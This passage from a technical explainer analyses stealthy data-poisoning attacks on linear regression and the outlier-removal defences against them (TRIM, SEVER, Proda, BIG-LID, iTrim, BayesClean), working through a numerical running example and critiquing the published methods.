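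The penalty matters for the running example, where the false points lie below the line at one end and above it at the other. But the attacker can avoid it and do about as much damage by putting all the false points at x = 5, a distance σ below the line, which makes R zero. At a poison share of 20%, this raises the clean MSE by 0.090, compared with 0.088 for the balanced arrangement. The attacker could also put the first batch at one end and the second at the other, so that each batch has zero risk and the finished set is still balanced.

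R also takes no account of the features. A false point 2σ from the line has the same risk at x = 0, where it can barely change the slope, as at x = 5, where it changes it the most. The attacker therefore has no reason to give up leverage. In the running example, 40% of the training data would sit at exactly two values of x, which a histogram of x would show. With 88 features, the corners of the allowed range are usually far from any genuine record, so a filter like Frederickson's could reject a point there even if its residual was small. The attack starts from copies of genuine records, so some points may stay near real data if the search stops early, but R does not penalise them for moving away.

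Finally, R uses residuals from the clean model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the defender sets detection thresholds on clean data, so a point's risk does not depend on how many others the attacker has already added. This simplifies the calculation, but a defender who has only the poisoned data would measure residuals from a line that the attack has already moved, and could get quite different values.

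### Putting damage and risk on the same scale

R grows with the fourth power of distance, and the damage only with the square. At a poison share of 20%, moving the false points from r = σ to r = 10 raises the loss L from 0.76 to 3.78. It raises R from 0 to 2,429, with each point scored on its own. The gross outliers win only if

α × 3.02 > (1 − α) × 2,429,

which means that α has to exceed about 0.999. Nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1 describes the same attack.

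Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show this effect in an artificial example. With α = 1 the poisoning point becomes an outlier, but with α = 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 it stays among the genuine points. Muñoz-González and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their 2019 attack on classifiers. When the share of poisoned data was small, the victim's loss had so little influence on the generator that the generator learned mainly to avoid detection. They recommended training the generator with a larger share of poisoned data than the attacker meant to inject.

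The 2026 paper's remedy is to divide each term by a reference value. For R, this is the risk of the points that the attacker would choose at α = 1. For L, it is the loss of the model just before the attacker adds the current batch. In the running example the reference for R is 2,429, so the normalised risk is 1 for the gross outliers and 0 for the mild points. If the attacker writes the whole 20% as a single batch, the reference for L is the clean model's loss of 0.72. The normalised damage is then 5.25 for the outliers and 1.06 for the mild points. The outliers win if

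α × 4.19 > (1 − α) × 1,

or when α exceeds about 0.19. (Scoring the two ends together as one batch would hardly move either switch.)

An attacker who can choose any distance up to 10 moves through the values in between:

| α | Best r without normalisation | Best r with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.21 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 10 |
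| 0.9 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.74 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Normalisation helps, but it does not put the two objectives on the same scale. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write that they divide each objective by its maximum. This is at least approximately true for the risk, which then runs from 0 to about 1. But they divide the damage by the loss before the batch, which is closer to a minimum than to a maximum, so the normalised damage starts near 1 and has no fixed upper limit. They acknowledge that using this loss is a heuristic, but defend it as a good guide to the range of values.

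Marler and Arora list dividing by the maximum and dividing by the minimum as separate methods. The method they call most robust subtracts the minimum and then divides by the difference between the maximum and the minimum, so that every goal runs from 0 to 1. In the running example, this method would put the switch between gross and mild points at 0.5. The attacker would also need to know the largest damage each batch could do, which depends on all the batches before it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give this requirement as their reason for using the simpler reference.

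### Two passes through the data

The attacker doesn't know either reference value at the start, so a stealthy attack takes two passes. The first runs the attack without any regard for stealth:

1. Set α to 1 and both reference values to 1.
2. Compute a batch of false points, put them in place of genuine ones and record their R on the clean model.
3. Repeat the second step for every batch, and keep the largest R as the reference for risk.

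The attacker then goes back to the unpoisoned training set and runs the attack again with the α they want:

1. Train the model on the current training set and record its loss on the validation data. This is the reference for damage.
2. Compute a batch of false points as in the first pass, but with the normalised objective and the chosen α.
3. Return to the first step with the next batch.

For the first batch, the reference for damage is the clean model's loss. Each later batch starts from a model that earlier batches have damaged, so the reference for damage changes with each batch, while the reference for risk stays fixed. The attacker also scales each gradient to a fixed length, which speeds up the search. This scaling cannot replace normalisation, because a gradient dominated by R still points in the direction that lowers R.

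On the loan data, each pass takes 21,600 training steps, plus the same number of backward steps to find the gradients. An attacker comparing several values of α can reuse the result of the first pass but has to repeat the second pass for each value.

The first pass finds the points that do the most damage, which are not necessarily those with the highest risk. They are the same in the running example because damage and risk are both greatest at r = 10. With many features, a point could do more damage through extreme features than through an extreme label. The reference would then be below the true maximum of R, so the normalised risk could exceed 1 and the attack would be somewhat stealthier than expected from its α.

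### What a given α means

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call α the "stealth factor" and say that normalisation makes it interpretable. They compare attacks at α values of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 across four data sets, and describe 0.3 as stealthy with some effectiveness and 0.1 as dominated by stealth. A lower α gives milder poisoning points within one set-up, but the same α can correspond to very different attacks in different set-ups.

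Batch size is one reason the attacker's choice of r varies. In the running example, an attacker with α = 0.3 who writes 20% of the data at once chooses r = 9.5. If the first batch is 7.5% of the data, the same attacker chooses r = 4.5, because a smaller batch does less damage but has the same average risk. In the 2026 experiments the batch is always close to 7.5% of the training set, so batch size does not affect comparisons between the four data sets.

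The allowed range has a larger effect because it determines the reference for risk. With a first batch of 7.5%, α = 0.1 and an allowed distance of 10, the attacker chooses r = 2.5, or about 2σ, which is fairly discreet. If the allowed distance doubles to 20, the reference for risk becomes 16 times as large and the attacker chooses r = 8.9, which is more than 7σ and obvious. The stealthy attacker stays below the limit in both cases.

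Noise in the data matters in the same way. Halving σ while keeping the range at 10 also takes the attacker from about 2σ to more than 7σ. The clean model's loss is lower on less noisy data, so the same absolute damage counts for more after normalisation. At the same α, false points will therefore tend to be more conspicuous in a data set that a straight line fits well than in one it fits poorly.

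The meaning of α can change within a single attack. In the running example, a first batch of 7.5% at r = 10 raises the MSE from 1.44 to 2.72. The attacker divides any later damage by 2.72 instead of 1.44, so each unit of damage counts for about half as much.

Frommann makes the general point that a weight's effect depends on how the goals are scaled and on the shape of the trade-off between them, although people often read weights as direct statements of preference. A limit on the residual would be easier to interpret. Marler and Arora describe this approach as optimising the most important goal and setting bounds on the others. In the running example, the attacker would maximise damage while keeping every false point within 2σ of the clean line, and "2σ" would mean the same thing in every data set.

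Such a limit is a hard constraint, but most objections to hard constraints do not apply to it. It does not depend on any particular defence, and it is easy to enforce for a linear model because the attacker can move any label that exceeds the limit back to it after each step. The attacker would still have to guess how far from the line is safe, but choosing α implicitly involves the same guess. To judge how stealthy an attack with α = 0.3 was, a reader would need to know how far its false points ended up from the clean model, relative to the residuals of the genuine points.

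## Why do defences that discard outliers miss these points?

A defender can fit a model to all the records, score each record by how badly the model fits it, and discard the worst. Most defences for regression are variations on this procedure. Some use the residual as the score, while others use the gradient, which measures how strongly a record influences the model's weights and, for squared loss, is the residual multiplied by the features. Either way, the defender assumes that poisoned points have larger residuals or gradients than clean ones, even on a model that the poisoned points helped to fit.

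### Masking and swamping

Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data, describes two ways in which this assumption fails. In masking, outliers hide one another by pulling the model towards themselves, which shrinks their residuals. In swamping, the displaced model makes clean points look like outliers.

Both happen to the letting agent if the attacker enters the false flat (80 square metres for 400 euros) twice. The false flat's residual is −820 on the clean line. Adding one copy to the data moves the line and shrinks the residual to −482, and adding the second shrinks it to −342. The genuine 80-square-metre flat was 20 euros off the clean line but is now 458 euros off, more than any other record. A defender who discards the worst-fitting flat therefore removes a genuine one and keeps both false ones.

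A common test divides each residual by its standard error and flags any point where the result, the studentised residual, exceeds 3. The standard error is estimated from the same poisoned data. The squared residuals average to the MSE, so at most one point in nine can lie more than three times the root of the MSE from the line. Correcting for leverage changes this limit only slightly in a large data set. If more than 11% of the points are poisoned, the test cannot flag them all, however extreme they are.

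It can become unreliable well before that. Simonov (2024), in *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, a master's thesis at Delft, used studentised residuals to look for records whose labels an attacker had raised to the maximum. All these records came from one region of the feature space. The test's F1 score, which would be 1 if it flagged every poisoned point and nothing else, was 0.98 on the Warfarin data at a poison share of 2.9%, 0.79 at 3.6% and 0.70 at 6.9%. On house prices it fell less, from 0.97 at 3.4% to 0.87 at 6.4%. Simonov attributes the decline to the poisoned points becoming less outlying as the model trains on more of them. This is masking, though the thesis doesn't use the word.

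### Huber regression and RANSAC

Huber regression limits the influence of large residuals by using a loss that grows with the square of the residual up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. A rent far from the model's prediction therefore influences the fit no more than one whose residual is at the threshold.

Huber regression limits the influence of a point's residual but not of its features, so a point with high leverage can still move the line a long way. This probably explains why it barely suffered from the Flip attack, which puts false labels on realistic features, but could do badly against the optimisation attack of 2018. Jagielski and colleagues found a case in which Huber regression's error under that attack was 3.28 times as large as with no defence. They attribute this to the similarity between their poisoned points and genuine data, but their attack tends to place points at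 the edges of the feature range, so leverage seems the more likely cause.

Mild poisoned points don't reach the threshold. In the running example, with a poison share of 40% and false points 2σ from the clean line y = 0.8x, the fitted slope is 0.48. At x = 5 the fitted line predicts 2.4 and the false label is 1.6, so the absolute residual is only 0.8. A Huber threshold of 1.35σ, or 1.62, therefore leaves the poisoned points at full weight but reduces the weight of the roughly 29% of clean points whose residuals exceed it.

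RANSAC, another classic method, fits many models to small random samples instead of one model to all the data. It counts how many records lie close to each model and keeps a model that has enough records close to it. In the running example, two points determine a line, and 36% of random pairs are entirely clean, so RANSAC will find lines close to the clean one. But if "close" means within σ, the clean line has 41 points in every hundred close to it, while a line through the two groups of poisoned points has about 68 (all 40 poisoned points and 28 clean ones).

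With many features, RANSAC may not find a sample free of poison. A linear model of the loan data needs at least 89 records, and when 20% of the records are poisoned, only about one in 420 million samples of that size is clean. Jagielski and colleagues used larger samples and found that RANSAC reduced the damage on house prices but left the error at 4.66 times that of the clean model.

They also tested RONI (Reject On Negative Impact), a method from spam filtering that trains a model with and without each record and rejects those that make it worse. With RONI, the model's error was 18% higher than with no defence. RONI can catch a single email that contains every word in the dictionary, but when hundreds of points cause the damage together, removing any one of them changes very little.

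### How TRIM works

TRIM is the trimming algorithm that Jagielski and colleagues designed to replace these methods. The defender has to tell it how many of the N records are genuine. If that number is n, TRIM proceeds as follows:

1. Pick n records at random and fit a model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all N records on this model and select the n smallest.
3. Fit a new model to the selected records.
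4. Repeat the second and third steps until the loss stops falling.

A record that TRIM discards in one round can return in the next. Each round, TRIM selects the records with the lowest loss under the current model, then fits the model that minimises the loss on those records, so the loss on the selected records never rises. There are finitely many possible selections, so the process must end. Wen and colleagues point out that TRIM could take exponential time in the worst case, but in the 2018 experiments it needed a few dozen rounds at most and took 0.02 seconds on the house price data.

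In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues found that TRIM kept the MSE within 1% of the clean model's at poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. For LASSO on house prices, the MSE was even 6.42% lower than the clean model's, perhaps because TRIM also removed some genuine outliers. However, they gave TRIM the true number of poisoned points and tested it only against attacks that weren't designed to be stealthy.

### One round of trimming

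The running example shows how much the second condition matters. TRIM fits its first model to a random selection of points, which in a large data set contains about the same share of poison as the whole, so that model is close to one fitted to all the data.

TRIM can discard gross outliers even when they distort the first fit. When 20% of the points are poisoned and lie 10 from the clean line, the fitted line is almost flat, but it is still 5.7 away from the false labels. Very few clean points are that far from it, so about 19 of the 20 largest residuals in every hundred points belong to poisoned points. The line fitted without those 20 points is close enough to the clean one for TRIM to discard the remaining poisoned points.

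When 40% of the points are poisoned and the distance is 2σ, every poisoned point has a residual of 0.8. A clean point's residual combines its own noise with the error of the displaced line, and it exceeds 0.8 for about 61% of clean points, or 36 of the 60 in every hundred points. TRIM must discard 40 points, so it removes these 36 first and then 4 poisoned ones. It keeps 24 clean points and 36 poisoned ones.

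| Poison share before | Distance from the clean line | Residual on the fitted line | Clean points discarded per 100 | Poisoned points discarded per 100 | Poison share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 5.7 | 1 | 19 | 2% |
| 20% | 2.4 (2σ) | 1.4 | 20 | 0 | 25% |
| 40% | 2.4 (2σ) | 0.8 | 36 | 4 | 60% |

In the middle row, the poison share is the same as in the hardest 2018 tests, but the first round of trimming removes only clean points. TRIM's success in those tests therefore depended on how extreme the poison was, not just on how much there was.

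Further rounds make the fit worse. At a share of 40%, the slope falls from 0.48 to about 0.35 after the first round. The poisoned points are now only 0.15 from the line, and all 40 are back in the selection. TRIM settles at a slope of about 0.33, where the MSE on clean data is 1.9 above that of the clean model, compared with 0.85 above it without any defence.

A better search would not help, because TRIM looks for the selection with the lowest loss, and the poisoned selection has a far lower loss than the clean one. The MSE is about 0.08 on the 60 points that TRIM ends up with, compared with 1.44 on the 60 clean points. The example does favour the attacker, because the poisoned points lie on a line of their own with no noise.

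The poisoned points would be easy to identify if the defender could measure residuals from the clean line. Discarding the 40 points with the largest residuals would then remove about 37 poisoned points and only 3 clean ones.

### What TRIM's theorem guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues proved a theorem about TRIM that holds for any poisoned points whatsoever, provided that most of the data is clean. In terms of the poison share ε, it guarantees that

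MSE on a subset of the clean points ≤ (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) × clean loss.

The clean loss is the clean model's loss on all the clean points, and the subset contains at least a fraction (1 − 2ε) / (1 − ε) of those points.

To prove the bound, suppose that TRIM has found the best possible selection of n points from n clean points and p poisoned ones. The n clean points are themselves a possible selection, so the loss on the best selection is at most the clean loss. At most p of the selected points are poisoned, so at least n − p are clean. The total squared error on these clean points is at most that of the whole selection, which is at most n times the clean loss. Their mean squared error is therefore at most n/(n − p) times the clean loss.

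| Poison share (ε) | Share of clean points covered | Largest possible error on them (multiple of clean loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 1.13 |
| 20% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 30% | 57% | 1.75 |
| 40% | 33% | 3 |
| 45% | 18% | 5.5 |

Jagielski and colleagues quote a factor of 1.25 for 20% poisoning, but the percentage in their theorem is the ratio of poisoned points to clean points. Twenty poisoned points for every 100 clean ones make up 16.7% of the combined data.

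The guarantee applies to the best possible selection, but TRIM may stop at a worse one, as Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee also covers only some of the clean points. They argue that when there is little poison, the error on these points should be close to the error on all the clean data. That would be reasonable for a random subset, but TRIM selects the clean points that best fit its own model.

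In the running example at a share of 40%, the theorem limits the MSE on a third of the clean points to 4.32, three times the clean loss. The 20 clean points that TRIM selects are within this bound, with an MSE of about 0.23. The attack still succeeds, because the MSE on the clean data as a whole is 3.3, more than twice that of the clean model.

### SEVER: looking for a common direction

A large group of poisoned points can damage a model without any one of them standing out, as long as they all pull it the same way. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) proposed a defence that looks for this shared pull. The defence fits a model to all the data, computes each point's gradient and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary the most (the top singular vector) and scores each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.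 It discards the points with the highest scores, refits the model and repeats.

To test SEVER, Diakonikolas and colleagues built an attack on ridge regression that places nearly identical outliers at a chosen location, so that the model's weights go to zero and its predictions no longer depend on the inputs. On drug activity data with ten outliers for every hundred clean points (a poison share of 9.1%), SEVER reached a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.23 for the clean model and between 1.51 and 2.33 for six simpler baselines. In many tests, most of the baselines did worse than removing nothing. The outliers' losses and distances were well within the normal range, so the filters mostly discarded good data, which gave the outliers more influence.

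SEVER can also miss outliers. In a spam-filtering test, some had no gradient at first because the poisoned classifier got them right. SEVER could detect them only after it had removed others. In 6 of 48 attacks, two rounds of filtering left a substantially higher error, up to 13.5%. A third round reduced it to 7.4% or less.

SEVER's approach works less well in the running example. At a poison share of 40%, the direction with the most variation is the slope. Each poisoned point has a residual of 0.8 at a distance of 5 from the centre, so its score is (0.8 × 5)² = 16. The poisoned points all pull the same way, and because the model has settled where all the pulls balance, the clean points must on average pull the other way. Noise makes some of the clean points pull much harder, and about 31% of them score above 16.

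Diakonikolas and colleagues used four rounds, each of which discarded half the assumed share of outliers. Here the first round would discard 20 of every hundred points, about 18 of them clean, and the slope would fall from 0.48 to about 0.37. Losing clean points far from the centre is especially harmful because they are the most likely to get high scores and do the most to hold the slope in place.

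### Proda: guaranteeing a clean group

Wen and colleagues developed Proda as an improvement on TRIM. Like RANSAC, it starts from many small random groups, and it draws enough of them to make it almost certain that at least one contains no poison. If each group has γ points, the chance that all β groups contain some poison is

(1 − (1 − ε)^γ)^β,

and Proda chooses β so that this is below 1 in 100,000. It fits a model to each group, selects the n points closest to that model, fits a second model to them and records the MSE. The defender uses the selection with the lowest MSE.

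In the running example, groups of two points are enough to define a line, and Proda needs only 26 groups at a poison share of 40%. About one pair in twelve consists of a poisoned point from each end. The selection that grows from such a pair has an MSE of about 0.08, compared with about 1.3 for one that grows from the clean line. Proda is almost certain to draw a clean group, but if it also draws one of these poisoned pairs, it chooses the selection grown from that pair because its MSE is lower. The example shows that poisoned points in the winning selection can follow a pattern of their own, whereas Wen and colleagues argue that they must follow the pattern of the genuine data and can do little harm.

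The number of groups also grows very quickly with the number of features, because the group size γ has to be larger than the number of features. With a poison share of 20%, Proda would need about 800,000 groups of 50, and nearly five billion groups for the 88-feature loan data. Wen and colleagues describe Proda's running time as logarithmic, but they tested it on only the first three to eight features of each data set because of limited computing power.

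Their results are also hard to interpret. They compare TRIM and Proda by the MSE on the data that each method retains, and both have a lower MSE than the clean data. Any method that discards the points with the largest residuals will do well on this measure, whether or not those points are poisoned.

### BIG-LID: comparing points with their neighbours

Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, in *Closing the BIG-LID*, combined several kinds of evidence. Their defence first finds the training points whose small changes would most affect the error on a validation set. Poisoned points tend to be common among these influential points. For each of them, it then looks at the distances to the nearest neighbours and computes the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID):

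LID = −1 / (average of log(distance to neighbour / distance to farthest neighbour)).

A point in a crowd has some neighbours that are much closer than others. If the distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the LID is about 1. An isolated point's neighbours are all roughly equally far away, and distances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give an LID of about 19. BIG-LID fits two overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of these values and treats a point as suspect if it probably belongs to the curve centred on higher values. It gives suspect points less weight in the next fit and repeats the process. The defender then uses the model with the lowest validation error.

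Weerasinghe and colleagues lowered the weights of suspect points instead of removing them, because so many suspects were clean that removing them increased the overall error. They also tested other defences against an attack on nonlinear regression that limited how far each poisoned record could move from the genuine record it started as. At a poison share of 10%, the attack raised the MSE of an undefended model by 7.4% to 28.8%, depending on the data set. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression did worse than no defence in most of the tests. Weerasinghe and colleagues suspect that TRIM did more harm by discarding clean points than good by removing poisoned ones. With BIG-LID, the MSE rose by less than 5% on two of the three data sets for poison shares up to 6%.

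They also tested an adaptive attack designed to keep the LID of its poisoned points low, and it raised the MSE by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, because they attribute the failure to the attacker's search method, in which the gradient points the wrong way because a point's nearest neighbours change as it moves. An attacker could try to lower the LID more directly by packing poisoned points close together so that they become one another's neighbours, which would be a form of masking based on distances instead of residuals. The defence also depends on a validation set, and if that set contains poison too, its error doesn't reliably show which points are influential or which model is best.

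### Guessing the poison share

Most of these defences need to know how much of the data is poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic and add that a wrong guess can harm a model even if no one has attacked it.

Müller and colleagues tested TRIM on three data sets that contained four false records for every hundred genuine ones. When they set TRIM's estimate of the amount of poison too low, some poison stayed in the data and the test error rose. When they set it too high, TRIM discarded genuine records and the error also rose. The genuine records with the largest residuals are often the unusual ones, such as patients who need an exceptionally high dose of Warfarin, and a model trained without them can't learn to predict them.

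Wen and colleagues suggest assuming a poisoned share of 20% when the true share is unknown, and say that the main drawback of guessing too high is a longer running time. But Proda, like TRIM, selects a fixed number of points, so too high a guess makes it discard clean data. A guess of 20% is also too low for the attacks in the 2026 paper, which go up to 45%.

Choosing the guess on validation data is risky because, if the defender has only one data set, the validation data may also be poisoned. Müller and colleagues therefore designed iTrim, which uses the training error instead. It runs TRIM with increasing guesses and records the loss on the retained data each time. The loss drops sharply as each increase removes extreme poisoned points, then levels off once they are gone. iTrim stops at the first guess that lowers the loss by less than 0.001, with labels scaled from 0 to 1.

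iTrim worked well against Flip, the attack introduced in the same paper. On the Warfarin data with 2% poison, the average error of all seven models was between 2% below and 3% above that of the clean models. Across 26 data sets, with up to ten false records for every hundred genuine ones, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of fourteen per hundred. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 gave similar results because removing the last of the poison changed the loss so much.

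Mild poison produces no such drop. The typical clean MSE in these tests is 0.003. If the residuals of the poisoned data look like ordinary noise, discarding the 3% of points with the largest residuals reduces an MSE of that size by about a sixth, or 0.0005. This reduction is below the threshold, so iTrim would stop at its first guess above zero and leave nearly all the poison in place. If a defender kept increasing the guess in the running example, the loss would not level off until the guess reached 60%. TRIM would then have discarded every clean point, and the loss would be zero because the 40 poisoned points lie exactly on one line.

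## How does Bayesian data cleaning choose what to discard?

BayesClean, the defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, fits a model that predicts each label and estimates how far the real label is likely to fall from the prediction. It discards records whose labels fall too far from the prediction, given that estimate. The defender does not have to guess the poison share (ε) to decide how many records to discard, and does not need a trusted set (a small collection of examples known to be clean).

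### A line with error bars

Bayesian linear regression gives a probability distribution over possible values for each weight, whereas least squares gives a single value. It starts from a prior, which describes the weights that seem plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior.

BayesClean assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/β, where β is the noise precision, so a large β means little noise. Each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. A large weight precision λ means a strong prior belief that the weights are small.

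With these assumptions the posterior is normal too. For a line through the origin with one feature x, which is enough for the running example, it has

variance of the slope = 1 / (β × sum of x² + λ)

mean of the slope = β × (sum of xy) × (variance of the slope).

With many features, the matrix Σ = (βXᵀX + λI)⁻¹ replaces the slope's variance, where X is the table of features. The posterior mean equals the ridge regression solution with a penalty proportional to λ/β. When λ is small compared with the data term βXᵀX, the posterior mean is nearly the ordinary least-squares fit, so poisoned points pull both fits about as far.

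The prediction for an input x is a normal distribution around the posterior mean line, and its variance has two parts:

predictive variance = 1/β + xᵀΣx.

The first part of the predictive variance is the noise in the data, which would remain even if the defender knew the true weights. The second is uncertainty about the weights, which is larger for unusual inputs because a small error in the slope changes the prediction more far from the centre of the data. On clean data from the running example, where the noise variance is 1.44, the predictive variance at x = 5 is about 1.86 after 10 records, 1.48 after 100 and 1.44 after 1,000.

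### Learning the noise level

A full Bayesian treatment would average over all possible values of β and λ, since nobody knows them in advance, but this average has no exact formula. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, used the most probable set of values instead, and found that the resulting predictions were almost the same as those from sampling the full distribution. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do the same in BayesClean, but use one λ for all the weights. Tipping gave each weight its own precision, which drives many of them to zero.

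β and λ need priors as well. BayesClean uses gamma distributions with both parameters set to 10⁻⁶, which are almost flat on a logarithmic scale and leave the decision to the data. Leaving out these tiny constants, the procedure is:

1. Start with a guess for β and λ.
2. Compute the posterior distribution of the weights.
3. For each weight, compute γ = 1 − λ × (its posterior variance). This is close to 1 if the data determine the weight and close to 0 if the prior does.
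4. Set λ to the sum of the γ values divided by the sum of the squared posterior means.
5. Set 1/β to the sum of the squared residuals divided by (n − the sum of the γ values), where n is the number of records.
6. Repeat from the second step until the values settle, up to 300 times.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call this expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and adjusting the settings to fit them. But Tipping derived the noise formula they print by a different method, which goes back to the physicist David MacKay, and gave EM as an alternative. scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.BayesianRidge*, a ready-made Python version of the model, also uses MacKay's updates, and its default priors and limit of 300 rounds match BayesClean's settings. Unlike EM, these updates do not guarantee an improvement in every round. Both methods look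 for the same most probable values, though, so the difference probably has little effect on which records BayesClean discards.

### What poison does to the predictive variance

If β is fixed, more data can only shrink the predictive variance. Each new record adds to the sum of x², which lowers the uncertainty about the slope, while the noise term does not change. The labels do not appear in the formula for Σ, so a false record at x = 5 would reduce the variance by the same amount whether its label was 4 or −400.

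When the model learns β from the data, labels far from the line can raise the predictive variance by increasing the residuals in step 5. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues base their defence on this effect and illustrate it with artificial data, where the predictive variance grows as the share of poisoned points rises from 2% to 10% to 18%.

Their argument is that poisoned points from a different distribution can increase the sum of squared residuals, which implies a larger noise estimate. But step 5 divides that sum by roughly the number of records, so the estimate rises only if the average squared residual rises. In the running example, with a large training set and the false points at x = 5 and x = −5, this depends on how far they lie from the clean line:

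| Poison share (ε) | Distance from the clean line (r) | Learned noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.20 |
| 20% | 10 | 3.55 |
| 20% | 2.4 (2σ) | 1.35 |
| 40% | 2.4 (2σ) | 1.28 |
| 40% | 1.2 (σ) | 1.03 |

Gross outliers triple the noise estimate. Mild poison barely changes it, and doubling the share of poisoned points at 2σ lowers it slightly because the fitted line moves closer to them. In the last row, the model is more confident than it would be on clean data. With a poison share of 40%, poisoned points must lie more than 1.73σ from the clean line to raise the noise estimate.

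The second part of the variance does not help here either. With 1,000 records, a poison share of 40% and false points at 2σ, the posterior for the slope has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the true slope of 0.80 is about 31 standard deviations away. The model assumes that all the records come from one line with one level of noise, and its uncertainty does not include the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

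A larger noise estimate also does not help identify false records, because β is the same for every record. Only xᵀΣx differs between records, and its average, as a fraction of the noise variance, is at most the number of features divided by the number of records. For the loan data, that is 88/3,361, or 2.6%. BayesClean therefore ranks records in nearly the same order as the first round of TRIM, by the size of their residuals on a model fitted to all the records.

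The small adjustment that remains widens the margin for records with unusual features, when it should narrow it. The predictive variance is meant for new records, but the test applies it to training records. Training records with unusual features have already pulled the fitted line towards themselves, so their residuals tend to be smaller than average. This matters little in a data set of thousands of records, but more in one like Boston house prices, which has 253.

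### Accept, flag or reject

BayesClean turns the predictive distribution into a decision about each record:

1. Learn β and λ from the whole training set, poison included.
2. Compute the predictive mean m and the predictive standard deviation s for every record in that set.
3. Accept the records whose labels lie within 0.5s of m.
4. Flag those between 0.5s and 1.5s from m for inspection.
5. Reject those more than 1.5s from m.

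The defender then trains the final model on the remaining records. The final model can be linear or a neural network, but the Bayesian model that does the cleaning is linear in either case. If the true relationship is curved, the linear model will treat the curve as noise and may discard the records that a network would need to learn it.

In their experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rejected the flagged records too. The constant 1.5 therefore had no effect on their results, and BayesClean kept only records within half a standard deviation of the prediction. This cut is so strict that it discards 62% of the records even if the data are clean and the noise is normal. A defender who inspected the flagged records by hand, as intended, would still reject 13% of clean data outright and have to check another 48%, or about 1,600 records in a training set the size of the loan data.

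Carnerero-Cano and colleagues present BayesClean's lack of a preset rejection rate as an advantage over TRIM. They also use the same two constants for every data set and poison share. But setting one of them to 0.5 has much the same effect as assuming a high poison share. BayesClean goes down the list of residuals until they fall below 0.5s. With normal noise, it goes through more than half of the list even when no data are poisoned.

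### The rule as printed

The steps above follow the paper's description in words, which is to reject points outside a "confidence interval" around the mean prediction. The formula in the paper is different. It accepts a record if

|y| ≤ |m + 0.5s|,

and rejects it if |y| > |m + 1.5s|. This compares the size of the label with the size of a limit, and ignores the distance between the label and the prediction.

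Suppose the model predicts −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the label is also −3. The limits are |−2.5| = 2.5 and |−1.5| = 1.5. The label's absolute value is 3, which exceeds both limits, so the formula rejects a record that the model predicted perfectly. If the model predicts 3 instead, the formula accepts a label of −3.5 because its absolute value equals the first limit, even though the label is 6.5 standard deviations from the prediction. For negative predictions, the accepted and rejected groups can also overlap, although the paper describes them as disjoint. With a prediction of −3, a label of −2 meets both conditions.

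Negative predictions are common in these experiments because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescale each data set by its mean and standard deviation. If every label and prediction were positive, the formula would set only an upper limit, so it would accept any label that was too low.

In the running example, with 40% of the points poisoned at a distance of 2σ, the printed acceptance condition would keep all 40 poisoned points in every hundred, because their labels are closer to zero than the predictions are, but only about 15 of the 60 clean points. Such a defence would be unlikely to do as well as BayesClean did in the published tests, so the formula is probably a notation error and the experiments probably used the interval |y − m| ≤ 0.5s. The abstract of Carnerero Cano's thesis describes the defence as rejecting points "based on the model's predictive variance", which is consistent with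 the interval but doesn't confirm it. Anyone who programmed BayesClean directly from the printed algorithm would get a much worse defence.

### What survives the cut

The interval version does remove the poison in the running example. The figures below come from an idealised calculation that assumes a very large training set and false points that are all exactly the same distance from the clean line.

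With 40% of the points poisoned at 2σ, the fitted slope is 0.48 and the learned noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, so BayesClean keeps only points within 0.64 of the line. Every poisoned point has a residual of 0.80 and is therefore discarded. Both BayesClean and TRIM discard the points with the largest residuals, but TRIM's first round removed only 4 of the 40 poisoned points in every 100. BayesClean removes all 40 because it discards 81 of every 100 points.

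About 19 of the 60 clean points are left. A least-squares fit to them has a slope of about 0.51, whereas a fit to 19 clean points chosen at random would have a slope close to the true value of 0.80.

BayesClean keeps the clean points that lie close to the poisoned line. At x = 5, clean labels centre on 4, but the poisoned line predicts 2.4 and the cut keeps only labels between about 1.8 and 3.0. The clean points that survive there are those that noise pushed down by 1 to 2.2, so they all lie below the true line. At x = −5, all the surviving points lie above it. Points near the centre, where the two lines cross, are more than twice as likely to survive as points at the ends, but they carry little information about the slope. The refitted line therefore moves only about 9% of the way from the poisoned line to the true one.

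Because of this selection effect, the MSE on clean data after BayesClean is still 0.71 above that of the clean model, compared with 0.85 above with no defence and 1.9 above after TRIM. TRIM therefore increases the damage, while BayesClean repairs only a small part of it despite removing every false record.

Running BayesClean again on the 19 remaining points would not help much. Their residuals are spread almost evenly across a narrow band, so less than a third of the points lie within half a standard deviation of the fitted line. The second pass would keep only those five or six points, and the line used to select them is still wrong.

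A wider band would let more of the true slope through, but only if the poison stays outside it. The table compares the strict cut with a version that keeps the flagged points and rejects only those beyond 1.5s:

| Attack | Points kept | Poisoned points left per 100 | Clean points left per 100 | Refitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at r = 10 | All | 20 | 80 | −0.06 |
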